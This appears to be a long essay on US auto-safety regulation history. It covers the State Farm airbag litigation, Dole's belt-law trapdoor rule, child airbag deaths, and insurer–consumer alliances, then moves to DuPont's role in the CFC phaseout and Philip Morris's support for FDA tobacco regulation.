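Insurers replied with one of William Nordhaus's studies. He estimated that the delay would cost society about five times what it saved, and that a full repeal would cost a net $4.5 billion or so. Insurers would accept the delay for large cars if the department also moved up the deadline for small ones. In April the department adopted only the delay, and the same day it proposed to consider repealing the whole requirement.

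Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, wrote the first draft of the repeal on vacation in Colorado. When he returned, he told his staff that he had no alternative. Peck later said his staff had agreed that the standard was poor and had defended it only as a way to get airbags, but three senior officials told IIHS that they had made their disagreement clear. Christopher DeMuth, who reviewed the decision for the White House budget office, said his review was cursory because he and the president already doubted the standard.

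NHTSA announced the repeal on October 23, 1981, but did not dispute that airbags worked. In 1977 it had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these belts would be easy to detach. NHTSA reasoned that a detached automatic belt is no better than a manual one, because someone has to fasten it. It therefore could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points, and it thought such an uncertain gain did not justify a cost of about $1 billion. It also worried that people who had paid for useless belts would turn against safety rules in general.

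NHTSA used an argument against detachable belts to abandon passive restraints altogether. If most drivers had detached their belts, the rule would have made them pay more for protection they already had. In April, Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under President Carter and now represented Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen, had already told a House committee that the agency was letting car makers decide the issue, since they could offer the worst possible system and then point out that the public disliked it.

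Peck thought he could get airbags into cars without a rule. Soon after the announcement he flew to Europe to urge Mercedes-Benz to sell them in the United States.

### Why State Farm took the lead

Almost every important version of the rule had led to a lawsuit, so a challenge to the repeal was no surprise. People in the insurance business expected Allstate to bring it, because Allstate usually led on airbags and State Farm on bumpers. But Allstate's chairman, Archie Boe, was unwilling to take on the Reagan administration.

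State Farm could take over quickly because it, like Allstate, already understood the subject. William Haddon of the Institute had convinced State Farm's car safety specialists and its general counsel, Don McHugh, that passive restraints were better than manual belts. McHugh then persuaded the chief executive, and State Farm filed its petition only a month after Peck's announcement. State Farm's law firm, Arnold and Porter, directed the case, though Schaffer and Allstate still took part.

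Because the insurers shared a research institute, they could still challenge the repeal without their usual leader. If Allstate alone had worked on airbags, Boe's reluctance might have kept the whole industry out of court.

### The case in the appeals court

State Farm sued in the D.C. Circuit on November 23, 1981, and the National Association of Independent Insurers followed two days later. Both had to show that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this test, judges ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and alternatives and gave a reason that connects the facts to its decision, not whether it made the best choice.

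State Farm argued that NHTSA had repealed the standard because of one poor device, when it could have amended the standard to achieve its purpose. The insurers' association went further, arguing that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags even if no automatic belt worked well enough.

NHTSA answered that judges should defer to it on a technical question, and that it could not have banned detachable belts without starting a new rulemaking. State Farm cited the agency's own surveys, which showed that many people left manual belts undone because they forgot or could not be bothered. It argued that these people were also unlikely to bother detaching an automatic belt, so the belt would stay in use.

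On June 1, 1982, all three judges ruled that the repeal was arbitrary. Judge Abner Mikva applied a stricter test than usual because he believed Congress had repeatedly shown support for passive restraints. He wrote that belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points for the standard to justify its cost, and that NHTSA had no evidence it would rise by less. He also faulted the agency for ignoring nondetachable belts and airbags. Judge Harry Edwards did not join that part of the opinion, but he thought NHTSA had set out to reach a particular result regardless of the facts.

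In August the court set a new deadline of September 1983. But car makers had started to dismantle their passive restraint programs within hours of the repeal, and NHTSA now reported that they could not comply before September 1985. The insurers could not recover the time lost, even if they won every later ruling. The car makers' associations and the government appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed in November to hear the case, and the D.C. Circuit withdrew its order.

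### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court heard arguments in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* on April 26, 1983, and ruled on June 24. All nine justices found fault with the repeal, but they split 5 to 4 over detachable belts.

The Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association wanted judges to treat a repeal as leniently as an agency's decision never to make a rule. The justices unanimously refused, because the 1966 safety act provides for the same court review whether NHTSA establishes a standard or revokes one, and because an agency that reverses itself has to explain why. The justices also rejected Mikva's stricter test. State Farm had already conceded that point, although the test favored its side.

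The justices were also unanimous about airbags. NHTSA had found in 1977 that airbags were effective and worth their cost, and still considered the technology sound in 1981. White reasoned that if detachable belts would not work, NHTSA should logically have required airbags, or at least explained why it didn't. NHTSA had not written a sentence about that option. Lawyers for the car makers and the government offered reasons in court, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but judges may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. White added that the industry's preference for belts was no excuse, since car makers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag for nearly a decade and lost.

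NHTSA had also failed to explain why it would not require belts that stay attached. One such belt had a long spool of webbing that let a person pull out enough slack to escape after a crash. NHTSA had treated this belt like the hated interlock and warned that people would fear being trapped. But GM had told the agency in 1978 that the design was as safe as a belt with a buckle, and the agency had found no serious problem with it. The four justices who dissented on detachable belts agreed that NHTSA had to explain this decision.

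The disagreement over detachable belts was about how to read uncertain evidence. Surveys had found that belt use was 84% in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts, compared with 34% in those with manual belts. NHTSA objected that the Rabbits had interlocks and that their buyers were not typical. White accepted that the agency could make this judgment, though one of his footnotes cites evidence that weakens it. GM had removed the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes, and belt use was still 70% in those with automatic belts, compared with 31% in those with manual belts.

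White faulted NHTSA for overlooking State Farm's point about habit. Someone who detaches an automatic belt has to reconnect it only once, and then it works on every trip until someone detaches it again. Surveys suggested that between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts at least some of the time, although only about 11% wore them on a typical trip. If the true share was 40%, and half of those who wore belts only sometimes began to wear them always, use would rise by about 15 points, which is more than Mikva's 13. If the share was 20%, use would rise by no more than 9 points even if all of them did so. The evidence therefore did not show that detachable belts would justify their cost. White left that question to NHTSA and ruled only that it had to consider the difference between detachable automatic belts and manual belts.

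Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the dissenters, who included Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Lewis Powell and Sandra Day O'Connor. He thought NHTSA had adequately, if not well, explained its view that the rule would increase belt use too little to justify the cost. He added that the agency seemed to have changed its mind because a new president had been elected. He considered that a reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits differently, as long as the agency obeyed the law.

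The Court agreed that the repeal was unlawful, but it then canceled the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back with instructions to return it to NHTSA. It did not order airbags or set a deadline. NHTSA could leave the standard suspended while it studied the matter, and could repeal it again if it found good enough reasons. The insurers had won a new decision, and it went partly their way. According to a later Justice Department brief, the government phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986.

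### Could consumer groups have won without the insurers?

The insurers most clearly contributed money and legal skill. The case lasted 19 months and passed through two courts. James Fitzpatrick of Arnold and Porter argued it before the Supreme Court, and Merrick Garland, a future US attorney general, worked on the brief. On the other side were the solicitor general, who argues for the federal government, and Lloyd Cutler, who had been President Carter's White House counsel. A consumer group would have struggled to pay for a comparable team for that long.

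The insurers had less of an advantage in standing, the right to bring a case. Standing usually depends on showing that a decision harms you. The D.C. Circuit's list of parties shows that three individuals sued with State Farm, and that another individual and a group called the Automobile Owners Action Council sued with the insurers' association. The insurers probably wanted them as parties in case the judges doubted that higher claims gave an insurance company standing. A motorist who might be hurt in a car without passive restraints had at least as good a case for standing, and Public Citizen could surely have found one.

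Insurers also had better data than consumer groups, but the data did little to decide the case. Reagan's officials already had Nordhaus's analysis when they delayed and then repealed the standard. In court, the strongest evidence against NHTSA was its own 1977 findings, its surveys of drivers and its 1981 statement that airbags worked, all of which any lawyer could have used.

It is harder to judge how much the insurers' credibility with Republicans mattered, though it did not stop the administration from repealing the rule. Senator John Danforth, a Missouri Republican, almost immediately introduced a bill to restore the standard. He later tried to stop NHTSA from spending money on its appeal, and his more conservative colleague Orrin Hatch joined him in arguing that an agency should not overrule Congress. There is no sign that State Farm persuaded either of them.

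Consumer advocates had made themselves less welcome. At Coleman's hearing in 1976, Nader had compared the delay in requiring passive restraints to attacks on civil rights. A compromise by the Republican senator John Warner would have made large manufacturers offer airbags on at least one line of cars, but in late 1980 Nader refused to support it because it also weakened the bumper standard. The House had just rejected a version of the compromise by three votes. An administration that wanted to help business could dismiss Nader as an enemy more easily than it could dismiss State Farm.

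Consumer groups were also divided. One of them, Consumer Alert, joined the car makers' side of the case.

Public Citizen or the Center for Auto Safety, two groups with ties to Nader, could probably have won on airbags without the insurers. Claybrook had made much of the argument six months before the repeal, and all nine justices accepted that NHTSA could not drop the standard without discussing airbags. The Center for Auto Safety filed a brief in the Supreme Court, as did Mothers Against Drunk Drivers and several health groups. New York's superintendent of insurance was a party to the case and might have continued it without the insurers. Nader and the Center had lost a lawsuit in 1972, but that case was about whether the government had to disclose its contacts with Nixon's White House, so it is weak evidence of their chances here.

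State Farm's side won on detachable belts by one vote, and Justice White's reasoning about habit closely resembles the argument in State Farm's reply brief. With a weaker brief, State Farm might have lost that point. NHTSA would still have had to reconsider airbags and belts that stay attached, but it could have rejected detachable belts on the reasoning it had already given. The insurers' lawyers therefore probably affected how much NHTSA had to reconsider more than whether it had to reconsider at all.

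## How did the fight over seat belt laws and airbags end?

The 1983 ruling sent Standard 208 back to the Department of Transportation, where Elizabeth Dole was now secretary. Dole believed that airbags worked, but she served a president who had tried to get rid of the rule. Her staff wanted a plan that she and the president could both accept, and her deputy, James Burnley, told IIHS that the staff became "fairly enamored" of state belt-use laws. These laws cost little and save lives as soon as people obey them, while passive restraints would come only in new cars and take years to reach most drivers.

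Dole's rule, issued on July 11, 1984, required manufacturers to put passive restraints in 10% of cars built after September 1, 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after that, and all cars from September 1989. But she would cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed adequate belt-use laws by April 1, 1989. An adequate law had to exempt people only for medical reasons, impose a fine of at least $25, and allow lower damages for crash victims who had not buckled up. The state also had to run an education program and evaluate the law.

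Critics called the cancellation clause the "trapdoor", and the 16 most populous states could have triggered it by themselves. The table shows what was at stake, according to the department's own estimates. Each figure is the midpoint of an estimate that compares having the device in every car with having manual belts that 12.5% of people wore.

| Protection | Deaths prevented each year |
|---|---|
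| Airbags alone | 6,190 |
| Automatic belts, if 20% of people use them | 750 |
| Automatic belts, if 70% use them | 6,270 |
| Belt-use laws in all states, if 40% wear belts | 3,220 |
| Belt-use laws in all states, if 70% wear belts | 6,720 |

Laws that covered only two-thirds of the population would prevent roughly two-thirds as many deaths as laws that covered everyone, or between 2,100 and 4,500 a year. They were a poor substitute for airbags. But most manufacturers still planned to install detachable automatic belts, and if only 20% of people used those, even badly obeyed laws would save almost three times as many lives as the belts. Dole thought automatic belts were the worst outcome and tried to steer manufacturers away from them. During the phase-in, a car with an airbag for the driver and any passive restraint for the front passenger counted as one and a half cars.

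Automatic belts did better than she feared. In 1987 NHTSA's observers found that 77% of drivers whose cars had the common unmotorized lap-and-shoulder kind were wearing it, which supports State Farm's old argument that people would leave automatic belts fastened out of habit. But NHTSA later found that only one type, a motorized belt that could not be disconnected, reduced deaths by more than the rise in ordinary belt use had.

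### Belt laws designed not to count

Car makers founded a group called Traffic Safety Now to lobby for state belt-use laws. Insurers wanted people to wear belts, which also reduced claims, but every state law that met Dole's criteria made it more likely that the federal requirement for airbags or automatic belts would be rescinded. Insurers and their allies therefore supported belt-use laws that failed at least one of those criteria.

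New York had passed the first such law just before Dole announced her rule. The law set a maximum fine of $50 but no minimum, and the Institute asked the department to declare it inadequate. The department refused to judge any state's law. Burnley and Diane Steed, the head of NHTSA, later said they had wanted to let the process continue and get as much safety as possible from both laws and restraints.

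New Jersey soon capped its fine at $20, and Illinois barred courts from reducing damages. Massachusetts law would still require automatic protection in cars sold in the state if the federal rule disappeared. California adopted a "poison pill" that would immediately revoke its belt-use law if the department counted that law toward canceling the federal rule. James Fitzpatrick, who had argued State Farm's case before the Supreme Court, said his law firm had brought that idea into the negotiations.

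Burnley was dismayed, because he thought the criteria would make the laws enforceable. Most of the new laws were weak. By the end of 1986, only 8 of 25 let the police stop a car just because someone was unbelted. In the other states the police needed another reason to stop the car, and IIHS surveys found lower belt use there. IIHS holds insurers and consumer groups partly responsible. Yet Dole's criteria did not forbid such limits on the police, and a state that wanted its law to fail the criteria could simply set the fine at $20. The limits probably owed more to legislators who disliked belt-use laws, though a campaign for deliberately imperfect laws can't have made strong ones easier to pass.

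Weak laws still changed behavior. In the 19 cities that NHTSA surveyed, belt use by drivers rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987.

Kneuper and Yandle (1996), in *The Air Bag/Seat Belt Controversy*, tested two theories of voting against the states' decisions. One holds that economic interests determine the outcome, and the other that people vote to express support for popular causes such as car safety. Economic interests explained the results better. That fits the heavy lobbying on both sides, but it does not show which side won, because car makers and insurers both wanted belt-use laws. California's law was a victory for the insurers, but a law with a $25 minimum fine and no poison pill could have been one for the car makers.

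Insurers' support for safety laws also had limits. In March 1989 a lawyer wrote to an Alaska state senator on behalf of State Farm and Allstate, which together had about 45% of the state's car insurance market. The letter, *Seat Belt Legislation* (1989), supports belt-use laws in general but strongly opposes the bill in question because the state House had added a compulsory 5% cut in premiums. The companies said that claims did not justify the cut. They may have been right about the figure, but they were prepared to fight a safety law they otherwise favored in order to keep control of their prices.

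### The second State Farm lawsuit

State Farm sued almost as soon as Dole announced her rule. Other insurers, the state of New York and the national association of insurance commissioners joined in. They argued that Dole could not hand her authority to the states, and that she had never seriously considered having both belt-use laws and passive restraints.

In the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986), Judge Kenneth Starr declined to decide whether the department could legally drop its automatic-restraint requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt-use laws. He found that the question was not ripe, meaning that the harm was still too uncertain for a court to consider. The insurers had lobbied so successfully that they could no longer show they were likely to be harmed, and State Farm's own figures helped defeat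 its case. Twenty states with 60% of the population had passed belt-use laws, but apparently none of the laws met the department's criteria. Even if every other state passed an adequate law and the department made an exception for New York's, some of the existing laws would have to change before the total reached two-thirds.

State Farm replied that the cancellation provision was already doing harm by discouraging states from passing strict laws and insurers from asking for them. Starr answered that states could make that complaint themselves, and that uncertainty over lobbying strategy was not a real hardship. If cancellation looked imminent, the insurers could return to court.

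New York also argued that Dole should have required airbags or banned detachable belts. The court considered this claim and rejected it. Dole had cited the cost of airbags, and surveys in which 10% to 20% of people said they would probably cut a belt they couldn't detach. Two of the three judges thought these reasons satisfied the 1983 ruling.

Judge Abner Mikva, who had written the appeals court's 1982 opinion against the repeal, disagreed about New York's claims. He pointed out that more people would probably detach a detachable belt than cut a fixed one. He also thought Dole had exceeded her powers, because Congress had told her to regulate cars and she was using the rule to change state laws about drivers. As evidence of the harm, he noted that states were writing weaker laws to stay outside her criteria.

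State Farm lost the case, but the passive-restraint rule survived. On April 1, 1989, too few people lived under adequate belt-use laws to cancel the requirement, so it went ahead for all 1990 models. Hardly anyone outside the interest groups noticed. The country now had both belt-use laws and passive restraints, as insurers had wanted all along. Dole has never said whether she intended this.

### Ford's request divides the allies

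While the lawsuit was pending, the insurers made an agreement with Ford, one of their old opponents. Ford had helped develop airbags before it opposed a rule requiring them, and by 1986 it was selling driver airbags as an option. NHTSA had agreed to count a car with a driver airbag and an ordinary passenger belt as one complying car during the phase-in. After September 1989, the passenger would need automatic protection too. Ford asked NHTSA to postpone that requirement.

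Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director, said the company did not have enough engineers to solve the remaining problems with passenger airbags and also redesign every model by the deadline. Ford listed the danger to children sitting out of position among those problems. If NHTSA refused to extend the deadline, Maugh argued, airbags would disappear because manufacturers would fall back on automatic belts. In return for more time, Ford said it would "in all likelihood" put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year.

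Steed worried that a delay would seem to undermine the rule, and suggested that Maugh talk to the Institute. Brian O'Neill, its president since William Haddon's death, was sympathetic. In May 1986, Ford's Helen Petrauskas argued for the delay before his board of insurance executives. The board backed the request but wanted the delay to end by the 1994 model year.

Joan Claybrook of Public Citizen and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety opposed Ford's petition for a delay. They believed that Ford had all the engineers it needed, was exaggerating the problems with passenger airbags and cared only about profit. Car makers had been asking for more time since 1970, so their suspicion was reasonable. The Center also argued that a delay would discourage Mercedes-Benz, Jaguar and Porsche from offering airbags on both sides, but those companies' comments contradicted this. Maugh had asked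 O'Neill not to discuss the petition with Claybrook or Ditlow before Ford filed it, which probably did not ease their suspicion. When Ford presented its case to a coalition of safety groups, they were almost the only major members it failed to persuade.

The insurers had good reasons to trust Ford this time. Few people still expected state seat belt laws to cancel the federal rule, so Ford was no longer trying to escape it and was only choosing how to comply. It also chose the method that insurers preferred.

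In March 1987 the department granted the delay until September 1993. Steed later said the Institute's support had helped confirm the safety benefit. Other car makers then followed Ford. In May 1988 Lee Iacocca, who had complained about airbags to President Nixon and now ran Chrysler, announced that the company would make them standard equipment. State Farm finally offered a discount for airbags without waiting for claims data. In the 1990 model year, more than 2.3 million new cars (27%) had a driver airbag, but only 149,000 of them also had a passenger airbag.

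Ford therefore largely kept its promise about driver airbags. Claybrook and Ditlow were right to doubt that the extra time would solve the problem with passenger airbags. When the delay ended, manufacturers still had no good way to protect an unbelted child from the airbag, and none of them held passenger airbags back for that reason. But refusing the delay in 1987 would not have solved the problem either. It would have put more automatic belts on the road, or the same dangerous passenger airbags several years earlier.

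### Congress requires airbags

By 1991 NHTSA was extending the passive restraint rule to vans, pickups and utility vehicles while still allowing detachable belts. Four senators who thought airbags were clearly better introduced a bill to require them. They included John Danforth, who had fought the 1981 repeal, and Brock Adams, who had issued the 1977 rule as transportation secretary. Claybrook was one of the bill's main supporters at the hearings.

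After two decades of campaigning, the insurers and the Institute took no position on the bill, perhaps because they felt that the market was already giving them what they wanted. The car makers' association accepted the bill's aim but objected, mainly because it thought Congress should set a level of protection rather than name a device. It also asked for a slower timetable and got one. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in December 1991. It required airbags and manual lap and shoulder belts for both front seats in all new cars and light trucks by the 1999 model year.

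Buyers adopted airbags faster than the law required. By the 1994 model year, 91% of car models had them. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, treated this demand as a reason to doubt the value of safety regulation. Their argument has some support from Europe, where airbags spread without any rule.

American buyers had shown little interest in airbags before the phase-in. Ford had sold only 1,453 Tempos and Topazes with airbags by May 1987, when it cut the price of the option from $815 to $295. IIHS argues that the airbag industry would probably have died in the early 1980s without government support, and that Europeans became interested only after reading about American survivors. The rule forced manufacturers to choose some passive restraint, and once enough of them had chosen airbags for people to hear about the results, customer demand led to wider adoption.

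### A permanent alliance

Insurers and consumer groups formed a permanent organization in 1989, despite the quarrel over Ford. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the former opponents had created Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety to push for compulsory safety features and a return to the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit on interstate highways. According to Nader (2023), in *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety*, some insurance executives wanted to look better to their customers because consumer advocates had just beaten the insurers in a bitter California referendum on insurance regulation.

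Insurers fund Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety but do not control it outright. *About Advocates*, a 2009 statement by the group, describes a board with equal numbers of insurance organizations and consumer groups. The consumer groups provide no money but set priorities jointly with the insurers. In December 2009 the board elected two co-chairs, Bill Martin of Farmers Insurance and Joan Claybrook (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 2009).

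In 2023 Nader said the annual budget was only $2.5 million, contributed by a dozen or more insurers. Split equally among twelve, that would be about $208,000 each. Geico and Progressive, two of the largest car insurers, paid nothing. A safety law reduces insurers' claims whether or not they help to pass it, so it is a little surprising that any of them pay.

Nader also cites a 2020 study by the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation, which found that Advocates had contributed to 444 state laws and blocked at least 66 repeals. The study estimated that Advocates' work had saved insurers $773 billion since 1990. At the current budget, thirty years of work would cost $75 million, so each dollar would have returned about $10,000, which no lobbying group achieves. Many other organizations, including state agencies and police forces, also worked for those laws, so the $773 billion is better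 read as the value of the laws than as the value of Advocates.

The alliance was still active decades after the airbag dispute. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), its president, Catherine Chase, advised a House subcommittee on self-driving cars, and in 2023 the group pressed Congress for a larger NHTSA budget.

### Children killed by airbags

In 1984 the department acknowledged that it could not rule out an airbag killing a child. It thought children under three were most at risk and expected better sensors and child-seat laws to reduce the danger.

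Newspapers began to report deaths from passenger airbags in 1993, often in low-speed crashes that should not have seriously hurt anyone. By June 1998 airbags had killed 40 drivers and 65 passengers, and all but four of the passengers were infants or children. Most of the older children had been riding without a belt, and most of the infants had been in rear-facing seats placed in front of the airbag. Many of the drivers were short women who sat close to the wheel.

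The airbags were so forceful because of the passive protection that Haddon and the insurers had fought for. The federal test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. An airbag has to inflate very quickly to catch an unbelted man, and the inflating bag could break the neck of a child leaning on the dashboard.

The Institute was slow to see how serious airbag injuries were. In 1992 the car makers' association asked NHTSA to require a label warning that airbags could seriously injure or kill people close to the steering wheel. The Institute opposed the label, saying that sitting so close was dangerous in any crash and that the car makers had not shown a need for the warning. In October 1993 its newsletter described airbag injuries as a cause for "Concern, Not Alarm", although the Institute already knew of the deaths of two children and five or six drivers.

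By 1996 the Institute was itself publishing unfavorable findings about airbags. It found that passenger airbags cut front passengers' deaths in frontal crashes by 18%, but that 33% more children under ten died than it would have expected without them. NHTSA found a 13.5% increase for children under 13, a figure it included in its report but not in its press release. By both estimates, passenger airbags were killing more children than they saved.

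NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress* (1996) sets out the agency's plan to reduce the danger. The agency wanted "smart" airbags that would adjust to the person in the seat. In the meantime, it proposed stronger warning labels, less forceful airbags and switches to turn them off. The allies divided again over reducing the force. The Institute and the car makers supported it, while the Center for Auto Safety and a group of bereaved parents feared that weaker airbags would let more unbelted adults die. In March 1997 NHTSA allowed manufacturers to reduce the force, and most American models for 1998 had the weaker airbags.

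Deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to 6 in 2002. Weaker airbags explain only part of the drop, because parents had also learned to put children in the back seat. But later studies found no loss of protection for adults, so the consumer groups seem to have been wrong about this.

NHTSA nevertheless proposed in 1998 to bring back the 30-mile-an-hour test with unbelted dummies. Major insurers joined the Institute and the car makers in opposing it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which insurers funded, sided with the consumer groups in warning about the risk to unbelted people. In 2000 NHTSA settled on a test at 25 miles an hour. The group's disagreement with its funders is decent evidence that their money did not determine its opinions.

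By January 2004, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 11,347 drivers and 2,620 front-seat passengers. It later estimated that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags inflating in low-speed crashes, most of them in cars built before 1998.

### Did insurers oversell airbags?

When Dole issued her rule, NHTSA assumed that airbags alone would reduce front-seat deaths by 20% to 40%, and that airbags with lap and shoulder belts would reduce them by 45% to 55%. In 2001 it found that airbags with belts reduced driver deaths by 51%, within the predicted range, but airbags alone reduced them by only 14%.

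The insurers' own estimate was further off. In 1983 the Institute told NHTSA that 20% was too low and that the figure should be at least 35%, two and a half times what NHTSA later found. John Graham, a Harvard policy scholar who had praised the idea of driver airbags in 1984, told a federal safety board in 1997 that their benefits had been oversold. He thought passenger airbags had been oversold even more and were unacceptable in their form at the time.

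Defenders of the insurers can fairly point out that belt use had reached 79% by 2003. Belts save many of the people airbags would otherwise have saved, so airbags were bound to save fewer lives in total than people had predicted when hardly anyone buckled up. But higher belt use doesn't explain the 14%, which applies to drivers who were not wearing belts, and the Institute was wrong on that figure.

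IIHS also replies that airbags were worth having even at the lower figure, and that their balance of benefit and harm is probably like that of many drugs and vaccines. Graham largely came to agree about the cost. He and his colleagues concluded that airbags were about as cost-effective as other well-accepted preventive measures, and that moving children to the back seat would make them more cost-effective.

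The Mercatus Center (1998), a free-market research group, objected that airbags mainly helped people who refused to wear belts and were likely to increase severe injuries among people who did wear them. NHTSA's 2001 figures do not support the claim about severe injuries. Belts reduced serious injuries by 68% with or without an airbag. They reduced moderate injuries by 60% without an airbag and 73% with one.

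Malcolm Gladwell made a more damaging criticism in *The New Yorker* in 2001. He argued that Haddon and his followers were so attached to passive protection that they neglected belt-use laws, and that many Americans died as a result. The arithmetic supports his argument. Since belts roughly halve the risk of death, raising their use from 14% to 75% would cut deaths by about a third, more than twice the effect of airbags alone. Canada reached 92% belt use by 1994 through strict enforcement.

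IIHS answers that nearly every attempt to pass a state belt-use law failed until 1984. Car makers spent heavily on promoting these laws only because Dole offered to cancel the passive restraint rule in return, and she could not have made that offer if the insurers had accepted the rule's repeal in 1981. This is a good defense of what the insurers did in the 1980s, but it is less convincing for the 1970s, when the Australian results were already available and the insurers put most of their effort into airbags.

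## What happened when firms stood to gain from rules in other industries?

Auto insurers did not sell airbags, and competition would have forced them to pass most of their savings on to drivers. Three companies in other industries had more to gain from the rules they backed. The chemical company DuPont planned to sell replacements for the chemicals it helped to restrict. Philip Morris led the cigarette market when it asked for a law that would make it harder for competitors to catch up. SawStop, a maker of table saws, owned the patents on a safety device and asked the government for a standard that no other saw could meet at the time.

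### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, blew insulating foam and cleaned electronics. They drift to the stratosphere and release chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy large numbers of the ozone molecules that block ultraviolet light. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phaseout by 2000.

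DuPont owned more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It opposed restrictions for twelve years, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history that relies partly on help from DuPont officials. After two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the ozone theory in 1974, DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. According to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, the promise appeared as a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, and about two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

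DuPont lost the argument over aerosols when Johnson Wax and other consumer companies gave up CFC sprays and the United States banned most of them in 1978. European governments did not follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too many factories, which kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restrictions on other uses of CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organize a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. Estimates of future ozone loss then fell from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

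In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. That September DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, just after the Alliance did.

By then the most common CFCs earned DuPont little. Its substitutes were likely to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, and few competitors could make them, because each one required difficult chemistry and an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price, since the coolant was a tiny part of their costs, but they had no reason to pay it while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of substitutes that do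 less damage to ozone. If it sold 40% of the old volume at five times the old price, its revenue would double, and at ten times the price it would quadruple. Profit would rise by less, because the substitutes cost more to make.

A limit on supply would also raise the price of the remaining CFCs. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that chemical companies like his earn their money when a product is new and again when it is leaving the market.

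In return for its support, DuPont wanted a slow timetable and a treaty that gave European producers no advantage. It proposed first holding production at current levels, then making the change over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted a full phaseout within ten. At the London meeting, governments rejected a requirement that companies license their substitutes to developing countries, which protected DuPont's position.

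DuPont got its treaty but made less money than it expected. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and scheduled a ban on the most widely used HCFC. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a DuPont substitute, and this cut into the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. The treaty itself worked, and in 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

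DuPont said it had simply followed the science. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that no such discussion was needed because the company had in effect made the decision in 1986.

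Profit alone doesn't explain the timing of DuPont's change. CFCs already earned little in 1980, and DuPont's scientists had found possible substitutes by then, but the company fought the EPA and cut its research. Something other than profit must have changed by 1986. Steed and the Alliance's director had come to believe that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. *Ozone Depletion Revisited* recounts that Congress had told the EPA in 1977 to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer, so the agency had the legal means. An American rule would have repeated the experience of 1978, when European companies kept the customers that American ones lost, whereas a treaty would bind the Europeans too.

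The dates fit DuPont's own explanation just as well, because both of its major moves followed new findings. But each finding also made regulation more likely, so the dates cannot show whether the findings or the prospect of regulation persuaded the company. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves think the treaty needed the science, the politics and the profits together.

DuPont's support in 1986 was probably strategic, since the company had recently preferred no further limits and now expected harsh ones. Its motive had changed by 1991, when it was urging the EPA to speed up the phaseout. A company trying only to avoid something worse would have little reason to do that. DuPont had invested in substitutes and needed the rule to create customers for them.

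### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed in June 2009, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to regulate tobacco. The act banned cigarette flavors other than menthol and labels such as "light" and "mild". Companies now need the FDA's permission to sell new tobacco products, and the agency can set standards for what cigarettes contain. It cannot ban cigarettes or require them to have no nicotine.

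Philip Morris at first fought FDA regulation of cigarettes. When the agency claimed authority over them in 1996, the tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress had never given the FDA that power. By then Philip Morris was changing its position. In 1999 it had begun an internal Regulatory Strategy Project to obtain FDA regulation on its own terms, according to *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?*, an article from PR Watch, which campaigns against corporate public relations. In 2004 the company and major health groups supported the same bills in Congress (Givel 2005). The House rejected the proposal that year, but its sponsors tried again in 2005, and Philip Morris kept supporting the effort until it succeeded.

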